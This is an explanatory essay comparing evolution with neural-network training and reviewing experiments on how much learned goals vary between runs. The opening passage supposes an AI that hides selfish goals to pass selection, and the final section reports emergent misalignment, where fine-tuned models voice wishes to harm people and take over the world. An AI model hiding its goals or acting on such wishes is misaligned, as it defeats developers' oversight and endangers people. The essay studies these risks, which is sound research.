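A more intelligent animal might also work out what its breeder was looking for. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands how people select AI systems and hides its selfish motives to be selected. They agree that such an AI would probably try to subvert its own domestication, but point out that the scenario assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That is a good answer to the claim that selection would create selfish AIs. It is less reassuring about AIs in general, because training could produce an unwanted goal another way,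 as it did in the maze agents. An AI that hid such a goal would behave as its developers wished throughout training, so selection on its behaviour would not remove the goal, and different runs could produce different hidden goals.

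## What changes when selection acts on genes that build a brain, and training acts on the network itself?

Genes affect a person's goals only through a long chain of steps. Most genes specify a protein. Proteins control how the cells of an embryo divide, move and connect, and they give the brain its general layout, its rules for changing connections, and its built-in sources of pleasure and pain. The brain then learns for years from parents, friends, books and accidents, and eventually the person wants to become a nurse or to see justice done. Biologists use the term genotype-to-phenotype map for how genes, through development, produce a body and its behaviour. Selection acts on the number of descendants, at the end of this chain, but only changes in the genes pass to the next generation.

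Training changes a neural network's behavior much more directly. The network computes its output from its weights and input, and the gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the error in that output. If a language model insults a user during training and receives a low reward, the next training step changes the weights that produced the insult. To make people more polite, natural selection would need a mutation that alters brain growth so that, after 20 years of learning, its carriers insult others less and have more children as a result.

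### How much fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it holds at most two bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a lot of this is repetitive junk. The rest has to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

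A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection ends would fill about 450 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the human genome. Genes therefore cannot specify connections one by one. They have to encode rules that apply to many neurons at once, and growth and learning determine the rest.

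Training has no such bottleneck. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and training can adjust all of them at every step. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, over 1,000 times as much as the genome. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a network may need far fewer bits than its weights can store.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that selection could give our ancestors only a few bits of information per generation. This claim is less secure than the one about size, because MacKay's model, which included recombination and additive effects, allowed thousands of bits per generation.

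### Does a small genome favour real friends?

This size limit is a premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that gradient descent would probably not produce real friendship. Step by step, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Our ancestors did better when others took them for honest and loyal friends.
2. They had to look honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe.
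3. A complete guide to lying would not fit in a handful of genes, but genes that make someone care about honesty would.
4. Natural selection therefore built at least some people who really do care.
5. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate patterns, so a model can learn what a loyal friend would say in each situation without becoming loyal.

The third step leaves out the possibility that genes build someone who wants only food, safety and status, and whose brain learns from experience when loyalty helps to get them. This would take no more genes than friendship does, and perhaps fewer, because knowledge of when to lie would be stored in the brain's connections, which can hold far more information than the genome. A small genome favours motives with short descriptions, but these can include selfish ones.

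Only the second step, that our ancestors were not yet clever enough for such calculation, rules out the calculating friend. Lions support this reading. Their genome is about as small as ours, yet they routinely kill other lions' cubs, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention as an example of how unlike humans most evolved animals are. The bottleneck is therefore compatible with very different motives.

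If timing mattered more than size, the argument about AI should focus on how well a model can already predict which lies will succeed by the time training begins to reward honesty. A language model has usually read a great deal about deception by then, which is a better reason for worry than the number of its weights.

The fifth step is right about what a network can store. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes an experiment in which networks memorized random image labels in not much more time than they needed to learn the correct ones. Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that imitating someone does not require sharing their state of mind, since a sober person can predict what a drunk person will say.

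But networks trained on the correct labels do well on new images, which they could not do if they had only memorized a list. They have enough capacity to memorize the list, but they usually learn something more general because of inductive bias. Researchers have measured this kind of bias in simple versions of both maps.

### Why simple outcomes come up so often

Many genomes produce the same body part, just as many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. If there are a million times as many ways to produce one outcome as another, a random search will find the first a million times as often.

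Simple outcomes tend to have the most routes. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with monkeys at keyboards that have M keys each. A monkey that types digits directly has a chance of 1/M^1,000 of producing "01" 500 times in a row. If a computer treats the typing as a program, a command of only 21 characters prints the same digits, and the chance rises to 1/M^21. For a large class of maps, the probability P of an outcome satisfies

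P ≤ 2^(−aK − b)

where K is roughly the length of the shortest description of the outcome, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. When a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit. The formula does not prove that a particular map has this bias, so researchers have to check.

Johnston and colleagues tested this with a model of how proteins assemble. Each genome was a string of bits that described a set of square tiles and which sides stuck together, and the tiles then joined into a shape. They simulated the evolution of a population of 100 genomes, with every 16-tile shape equally fit. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, but the 17 most symmetric ones, about one in a million, made up around 30% of the outcomes. Selection could not have caused this, since all the shapes were equally fit. The symmetric ones were common because mutation produced them far more often.

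This made evolution more repeatable, though still not very. If all the shapes had been equally likely, two runs would have ended with the same one about once in 13 million tries. Because 17 shapes made up 30% of the outcomes, two runs match at least 0.5% of the time. One could often predict correctly that a run would end with a highly symmetric shape, but almost never which one.

Real molecules show a similar pattern. RNA molecules 30 letters long can fold into about 3 million shapes, but Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them in a database of natural RNA. The shapes that random sequences produced most often also tended to be the most common in nature (correlation 0.71). The researchers also randomly set 156 chemical parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle, and the yeast's actual rhythm was both the simplest and the most frequent result.

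Biology offers good evidence for simplicity bias in small parts of organisms, but hardly any about the motives that Yudkowsky and Soares want to explain. Johnston and colleagues warn that the bias may be weak in complex traits that many genes affect, and human kindness is surely such a trait. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the result to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program grows from a few numerical genes. It also acknowledges that clear evidence from the development of real bodies will be harder to get.

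### The same bias in neural networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The most common function should appear in about 1.1% of networks, the second in half as many, the third in a third as many, and so on, under a rule that closely matched the observed frequencies. All the common functions were simple. If the rule also holds for functions too rare to be sampled, the most common function is about 3 × 10^38 times as likely as the rarest.

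To extend findings about random weights to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training picks almost evenly among all the weight settings that fit the data, so that a function produced by twice as many settings is twice as likely to result. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) states the same assumption explicitly.

Later work has mostly supported the assumption. Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which stochastic gradient descent arrived at the frequent, simple functions about as often as random sampling did. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several other ways of measuring the bias on yes-or-no problems, which give consistent results. The bias also appears with many choices of starting weights. It begins to disappear in deep networks with certain activation functions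 (the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output) if the starting weights vary too widely, but developers do not normally use those settings.

A bias toward simplicity often helps a network handle new cases, but it can also make the network rely on the wrong feature. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks could separate two classes with either a simple feature or a more complicated one. They tended to use the simple feature even when it left a narrower gap between the classes. The review adds that simplicity bias can hurt performance on harder or noisier tasks. This bias was probably also the problem for the maze agents that ran to the corner.

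These results weaken the fifth step of the argument from the small genome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection has a much stronger bias towards simplicity than gradient descent does. Both biases are very strong in the cases researchers have measured, but nobody has compared the two on the same scale.

However, the results do not show that real friendliness is the simple solution, because that depends on what the network already contains. A model that has learned from human writing has concepts for both "be a good friend" and "say what this person wants to hear", and either could take very little to describe. Experiments with seven yes-or-no inputs cannot show which description is shorter.

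### Would a stronger preference for simplicity make reruns more alike?

A stronger bias toward simple solutions would usually make separate training runs agree more often. Suppose one solution to a problem takes 10 bits to describe and 100 others take 15 bits each. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, the simplest one appears in 24% of runs, and two runs find the same solution about 6% of the time. If each extra bit cuts the probability to a quarter, those figures rise to 91% and about 83%.

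A strong preference for simplicity doesn't always make results repeatable. If two solutions tie for simplest at 10 bits, even an unlimited preference leaves two runs agreeing only half the time. A strong preference can also increase the effect of history, because the shortest addition to a genome depends on what the genome already builds. In the empathy example, using one's own brain to model others was a shortcut only for a creature whose companions had similar brains. Natural selection might therefore give the same result whenever it starts from the same apes, but a different result when it starts from the ancestors of squid.

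Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that gradient descent favours simplicity less strongly than natural selection does. If so, then other things being equal, repeated training runs should differ more than replays of evolution from the same apes, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not draw this conclusion. Other things may not be equal, because gradient descent also favours whatever it can reach quickly from the starting weights, which can make runs agree even when the solution is complicated.

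### Is training like evolution or like a lifetime?

Several alignment researchers think the comparison so far, between gradient descent and natural selection, matches the wrong levels. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that engineers write to train an AI, and learning within a lifetime to the training itself. In his analogy, engineers take the place of natural selection, so nothing in the training run corresponds to it.

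Byrnes also gives a reason to expect engineers to keep that job. Automated search works well for things that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as the rules for recognizing a truck in a photograph. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles that people can understand, and they take so much compute to run that testing millions of them would be impractical.

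Quintin Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* applies the same comparison to goals. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuits, and people acquired their values by learning. Anyone who knows a person's learning process, reward circuits and environment can predict their values without knowing anything more about evolution. Gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking, as learning does in a brain, while evolution could affect a person's thoughts only through genes.

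Pope's later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, estimates how many updates a brain makes for each step of evolution. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step. When the person dies, everything the brain has learned is lost, except what they passed on through culture. No developer trains AI systems by running billions of learning steps, deleting what was learned, and then making one small change to the training code.

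This distinction changes what the best-known example of mismatch shows. In the usual account, evolution trained humans on the savannah, and they then behaved differently in a world with contraception. Pope replies that modern people grew up in the modern world, so they are a new training run with nearly the same code and different data, not savannah-trained humans moved into a new environment. The maze agents, by contrast, had finished training before the researchers moved the cheese.

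The reply is correct, but the example is still relevant. Evolution fixed a set of rewards that worked well in one environment but produced different results in another, and the same could happen to a developer who reuses a reward function. Byrnes has kept this part of the comparison, though his later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, calls evolution "not a great analogy" and prefers a fictional designer. As *A lens on the sharp left turn* retells it, a designer called Ev sets up the first human brains and then stays away for 100,000 years.

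Pope also gives a more basic reason why people do not aim at genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the idea of genetic fitness, so there was no variation in how much people valued it for selection to act on. People came to value things they could easily form ideas about, such as food, friends and dogs. A language model may well have an idea of what its developers want, in which case this obstacle does not apply. But it may also have an idea of what its grader rewards, and training could lead the model to pursue that instead.

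Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* matches the levels differently. It compares gradient descent to evolution, and a lifetime's learning to what a finished model picks up from the text in front of it, without any change to its weights. Buckman's argument is that pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than any person meets, and that adding a skill by changing the weights takes a large set of examples, while a person, or a finished model reading a prompt, can often learn from a handful.

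| In humans | In Byrnes's comparison | In Buckman's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Engineers writing the training code | Gradient descent |
| Genome | Training code | Weights |
| A lifetime's learning | Gradient descent | Learning from the text in a prompt |

Buckman concedes that large models have more parameters than human DNA can hold, and that a model starts a conversation far more capable than a newborn baby. These are serious problems for his comparison when the question is about goals. A baby has drives but no career plans or political ideals, whereas a model begins each conversation with most of its dispositions already in its weights. Gradient descent therefore seems closer to learning over a lifetime where goals are concerned, although Buckman's comparison may be better for predicting how quickly models pick up new skills. His comparison could also become more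 useful for predicting goals if AI systems start doing most of their learning after training.

### How much is innate?

Comparing training with a lifetime makes the most sense if people learn most of their goals. When CuriousApe11 asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) why people compare the two processes, Byrnes described two schools of thought. One, which includes Byrnes, holds that evolution mainly designed a learning algorithm. The other, which Byrnes associates with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, holds that learning during life matters less. Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to the second school and thinks this explains some of their disagreements with others.

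If human motives are largely innate, genes specify them fairly directly, and evolution produces them in much the same way as gradient descent produces a model's goals. A comment on *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* takes this view. It treats human values as a subject for evolutionary psychology and argues that one description of them is short enough to fit in the genome.

The size of the genome cannot settle the dispute over how much behavior is innate. It rules out a separate gene for every connection in the brain, but it doesn't rule out elaborate instincts. Spiders also have small genomes, and they build webs without being taught.

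Anatomy offers somewhat better evidence. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a learning machine that starts out a bit like an untrained network. The hypothalamus and brainstem, deep inside the brain, follow rules that evolution fixed long ago. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch and that the rest supplies the drives. Recent atlases of brain cells fit this division, since the deep regions have the greatest variety of cell types even though the cortex has far more neurons. We would expect this pattern if most of the detail in the genetic instructions for the brain specified drives. This evidence is indirect, because counting cell types does not show what the cells do.

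Both schools may be partly right, with innate drives and learned goals, though the two are probably not cleanly separated. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution in neural networks and found that the evolved structure changed how the networks learned and made them learn faster. The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete. If brains work like this, innate structure affects goals partly by making some of them easier to learn than others.

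### Similar brains with similar upbringings

If training corresponds to a lifetime, repeating a training run is like raising the same child again. In that case, we would learn little about how the result would vary from replays of evolution that start with apes or jellyfish. The relevant evidence is how much people with similar brains and upbringings differ.

Identical twins who grow up together are the closest human equivalent to two training runs with the same setup. They have practically the same genome, the same parents and the same schools, but they can end up with different friends, jobs and politics. Suppose that such twins had a correlation of 0.6 on some measure of values. The other 40% of the variation between people would then come from differences within pairs, such as chance in brain growth, experiences that only one twin had, and measurement error. For two pretraining runs on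 the same text, that figure would overestimate the effect of chance, because it includes the effect of different experiences. Reinforcement learning is more like the twins' case, since a model's early actions affect its later experience, much as a twin's choice of friends does.

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that goals vary by pointing out that individual people differ a lot in their values. They say this would be a bad sign for an engineer who wanted a predictable product, though some of the differences might disappear if everyone knew the same facts. This evidence is about what happens within lifetimes, so the objection that training is not evolution does not apply to it. But most people differ in their genes and upbringing, so the variety among them corresponds to the variety among models from different companies, not among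 training runs that differ only in their random seed.

Pope thinks that human lifetimes also provide much more evidence, since there are billions of people to learn from and the human species evolved only once. As a guide to how an AI's goals will relate to its training, Pope roughly gave 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to human evolution, and the rest to other sources, but later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning. Billions of people provide less evidence than it might seem, because they all have nearly the same learning process and the same kinds of reward circuit, like replicates of one strain in the bacterial experiments.

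Learning within a person's lifetime also produces a mismatch with the objective, but a milder one. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuits as much as possible but kill a family member. Most people would refuse to press it, so they do not simply aim at reward. Their values are still closely related to what they found rewarding while growing up. Someone who has loved dogs since childhood is unlikely to want a future without dogs, however powerful they become.

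The comparison offers less reassurance that an AI's values will be close to human ones. Byrnes expects engineers to copy something like the cortex's learning algorithm and write their own reward function, ignoring most of the brain's other machinery. An AI has no use for an instinctive fear of large spiders, and engineers may leave out the social drives too. The accidents of primate history matter again here, because they determined which drives humans have. Human writing describes what those drives lead to, and a model that learns from it may acquire some of the same goals without having the drives. Comparisons between twins cannot test this, because both twins always have them.

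## How much do learned goals vary when training is repeated?

Developers can repeat a network's training and change one thing at a time, which parents cannot do with a child. This lets researchers separate the effects of chance and history, as Xie and colleagues did with proteins. Repeated runs usually end with similar loss and accuracy, but their individual answers differ more. In the few experiments that tested goals or values, training history mattered a great deal, while the effect of chance ranged from negligible to decisive.

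### Kinds of path dependence

Some alignment researchers split path dependence into eight properties. These include how much finished models differ between random seeds, how much they differ when two companies implement the same method slightly differently, whether a test halfway through training predicts the final behaviour, and whether mechanisms that form early survive to the end. The researchers guess that these properties usually occur together, but they have no proof.

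If properties that a model acquires early in training persist, developers can examine and correct its goals while it is still fairly weak. But small differences between companies' training methods could then produce different goals. If the final model hardly depends on the path training takes, early tests are less useful, because later training may overwrite the goals developers observed.

In a discussion of the list, one commenter was willing to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another replied with the example of a small network that learned to draw a boundary on toy data. When a penalty pushed the network's weights towards zero for only the first 100 or so steps, the resulting boundary was still there at least 5,000 steps later.

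The second commenter argued more broadly that nearly all random seeds can lead to the same outcome even when a small, deliberate change to training would lead to a different one. Suppose only one seed in 10^15 produces a certain result. Selecting that result takes about 50 yes-or-no choices, since 2^50 is roughly 10^15, and a brief change to the training procedure can easily provide that much selection. The first commenter accepted this but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference in ordinary runs.

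The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Comparing training runs with different random seeds measures the effect of chance, while adding a temporary penalty measures the effect of a run's earlier history. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that another developer's models would turn out the same, or that no one could steer training to a different result.

### Repeated runs of language models

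An early experiment showed that models with similar scores on ordinary tests can still generalize very differently. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random seed. On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

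All those copies shared one pretrained model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining itself. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all on the same text. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in loss.

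Individual answers agreed less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If four answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Models this small get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes from questions where they do little better than guessing.

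Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size and compared the probabilities that models gave to every possible next word (strictly, to tokens, which can be parts of words). Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all words of A(word) × log(A(word) / B(word))

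Here A and B are the two models' probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly. If one model gives two words 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, it is about 0.53 bits. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in a text, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models give all words nearly equal probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
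2. Until about step 256, they learn how common each word is and rapidly become more alike.
3. Until about step 2,000, they begin to use the surrounding text, each in its own way, and quickly grow apart.
4. From then on, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster, and the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

The loss fell throughout, so the models were improving even while they were becoming less alike. By the end, models with different seeds agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they were further apart than they had started on rare words, where they had the least training data.

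Larger models reconverge faster, which suggests that repeated training runs of a frontier model may agree more closely. But that is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the study has about a thousandth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

Separate runs can also make the same temporary mistake. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested nine PolyPythia runs with 160 million weights, which differed in their starting weights, data order or both. They gave the models unfinished sentences in which one of two names appears twice and the other name is the correct ending. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the correct ending is "Mary". Early in training, every run went through a stage of preferring the repeated name. At the lowest point, the models chose correctly between the two names only 27.7% of the time on average,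 below the 50% expected from guessing.

The standard Pythia models recovered soon afterwards and ended close to perfect. A developer who tested one at the low point would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the finished model, even though the model's mistake was highly repeatable across runs. Low variation between runs therefore does not guarantee that a test halfway through training is reliable.

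### How long do the starting weights matter?

In the earlier example with an intended feature and a proxy, a small head start in the starting weights could decide which feature won. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how long real image classifiers stay sensitive to one property of their starting weights, the overall scale. They tried 25 scales, with ten seeds each, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

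Using plain stochastic gradient descent with small steps and batches of 128 images, the networks got more than 99.5% of the training images right at every scale. But accuracy on new images averaged 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam and two other popular optimizers, the gap between the smallest and largest scales shrank to between 4 and 5 percentage points. It disappeared with well-tuned stochastic gradient descent that used larger steps, weight decay and randomly altered images, which also raised accuracy to 94.2%.

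Das and colleagues conclude that the number of steps is a poor measure of how fast a network loses the influence of its start. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step of size η. If nothing else acted on the weights, then after K steps the starting values would have shrunk to

e^(−ληK)

of their original size. With λ and η both at 0.01, 37% is left after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. For mini-batch noise, the corresponding quantity is the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size. Smaller steps build up less of this noise, so a developer who trains slowly and smoothly preserves more of the network's history.

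The study averages over random seeds at each scale, so it measures the effect of deliberately changing the starting point and provides little evidence about variation between seeds. It also measures accuracy, and two equally accurate networks can rely on different features. Still, it is good evidence that ordinary training methods can erase some differences that gradient descent with tiny steps would preserve.

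Starting weights can also contain useful knowledge, as they do when developers fine-tune a pretrained model. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the influence of such weights with that of the network's architecture in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. They used meta-learning, which trains the starting weights on many small tasks so that the network does as well as possible on a new task after a single gradient step. Their version also adjusts the size and direction of that step. If training is compared to a lifetime, meta-learning resembles evolution, because it prepares the network for learning that happens later.

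The team trained 430 models of four kinds. In one task, each model saw five pictures of objects and had to work out a simple rule about their features, such as colour and shape. Models that started from random weights reached an average accuracy of 63.5% to 71.7% after 200 steps, depending on the architecture. Models that started from meta-learned weights reached 82.3% to 85.8% after one step. The starting weights therefore mattered more than the architecture, and meta-learned weights made different architectures behave more alike.

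This was true only for problems similar to the practice tasks, and all the architectures did badly on very different ones. Two companies with different architectures might therefore get similar behaviour from similar pretraining, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the similarity to extend to very unfamiliar situations, where differences in goals would show.

### Agents with different training histories

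Two systems that predict the same next word, or classify a photograph the same way, may still have different goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied goals more directly, using 298 agents trained in small mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it. Some agents learned one such goal, and others learned two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a second object that was worth no points.

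The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times each. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never belonged to a goal. Each agent's choices were largely consistent across pairs, though nothing in training required this. The researchers used three-quarters of an agent's results to give each object a score, much like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

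Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, presumably because the maze walls were also black. Earlier goals also persisted. An agent that had learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. An agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses came to favour crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, because it already favoured red.

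Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that has ten numbers per agent, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. If two objects have values a and b, the agent reaches the first with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target, which was about 1.4 in the fitted model.

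Suppose that all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross is then worth 0.7 because it is red, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with values of 1.05 for red, 0.7 for diamond and 0.35 for cross. It therefore prefers red diamonds to red crosses, even though red crosses were its most recent goal. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it would prefer red crosses.

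The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others, and allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. Its 57 constants are the same for all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted 87.7% of clear preferences. A version that used only the last goal got 77.3%, so earlier training clearly mattered. A version that left out the order of the stages got 87.1%, which suggests that order matters much less than in the example, at least on average. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, its error on agents trained on two was still only about half that of random guessing.

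Those percentages include cases where the agent often reached neither object. On the attempts in which it reached one of them, the full model was 79.0% accurate and the version with only the last goal was 71.7% accurate.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they did not directly measure the effect of chance, but their results put a rough limit on it. If history alone predicts 87.7% of clear preferences, two agents with the same history should agree on at least about 78% of them, since they agree whenever both match the prediction (0.877²) or both depart from it (0.123²). With the stricter figure of 79.0%, the minimum is about 67%. Chance could still determine many individual preferences, but it can't be the main influence on them.

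Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone could determine whether an agent followed colour or shape. This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which luck mattered most when the features were about equally easy to learn. In Brown and Young's mazes, some features were much easier to learn than others, so agents trained with different seeds would probably have followed the same ones.

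### How rare can the informative mazes be?

The choice of training mazes can also determine which goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training could produce an agent with the wrong goal if mazes that distinguish the two goals were rare enough. They then varied the share of these mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten to find out when this happens in practice.

Under standard training, agents went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, where the wrong goal was to collect keys even when the agent already had enough to open every chest. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it off the dish 1% of the time was enough to make agents seek the cheese and ignore the dish.

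The researchers' remedy uses regret, which is the best possible reward in a maze minus the reward the agent gets. In the earlier example with one distinguishing maze in 1,000, the corner-seeker's average regret is at most 0.001. But an adversary choosing the mazes could pick only distinguishing ones and raise the average regret to as much as 1. Minimax regret training searches for the agent that has the lowest regret against such an adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best worst-case regret also earns within ε of the maximum reward on any mixture of the mazes the adversary can choose from.

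In practice, a program estimates the agent's regret in each maze and replays the mazes with the highest regret. Every version of this method prevented corner-seeking when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The strongest version could also edit mazes and was given the best possible score in each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the best scores, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys. The method also needs correct rewards in the rare mazes, and developers may not have them for the unusual situations where an AI's goals matter most.

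The results are averages over several seeds, so they do not show how much individual runs differed. But the experiments show that a developer can change which goal training typically produces without changing what earns reward.

### Values in language models

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent of the biologists' design for language models' values. The researchers took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mixtures of the two groups' answers. Among a model's answers that match either group's majority answer, its agreement score is the share that match the first group's, so 0.5 means no preference.

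The training data affected the score much more than chance did. For one model, changing the share of Democratic answers in the data moved the score from 0.00 to 0.99. With three seeds for each combination of model and training method, the typical standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.076.

How much a model's initial preference mattered depended on the method of later training. The researchers took some models that already had a strong preference and trained them on a balanced mixture. Training them to imitate example answers removed the preference, whatever it had been, but most of it survived when they were trained to rank one answer above another. With methods that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could restore the balance for some starting models.

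Training history could also affect models that appeared to have no preference. The researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other group's answer. Of the answers this could have reversed, it reversed 58% in models that had been neutral after both stages of training, but only 5% to 7% in models that had once had a preference and later became neutral. A survey of the models' opinions would not have revealed this difference.

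It is doubtful how far these preferences count as values. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. The models had partly learned to choose certain option numbers, like the model in an earlier example that learned to choose answers by position. This is another case of goal misgeneralization, and it occurred despite low variation between seeds.

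Other studies of fine-tuning suggest that traits present in every training example are more repeatable than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three versions reasoned in Greek, which the base models never did. But their test scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the second version scored lower mostly because it did worse on logic questions.

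*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Across three fine-tuning seeds, some biases were consistent, while others ranged from almost absent to much stronger. Both studies fit the pattern from the bacterial experiments, in which replicates differed more in traits that nobody had selected for. However, three seeds are too few to estimate how often an unusual result occurs.

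### Misalignment that appears in only some runs

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming example of an unselected trait. After researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with two seeds each, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had a separate model rate the answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure copy scored. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

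| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34* | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34* | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the top two as consistently misaligned and describe the other three as inconsistent. That description somewhat exaggerates the role of chance. The insecure copy scored worse with both seeds in all five models, and in those three, one of the two results missed the threshold for significance. But the size of the effect did vary between seeds, more than doubling in two of the three.

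The timing of the misalignment varied too. The researchers saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, that copy came from step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Across the runs that became misaligned, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early often avoided it. A developer who took a safe stopping point from one run could stop too late in the next.

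Only the two largest models that had already been trained to follow instructions, each with more than 200 billion weights, were misaligned with both seeds. Experiments on small models alone would have suggested that the problem was rare or unreliable. This is also a reason for caution about maze agents, because a network with a few million weights may lack the concepts that would let a larger one generalize in a worrying or reassuring way.

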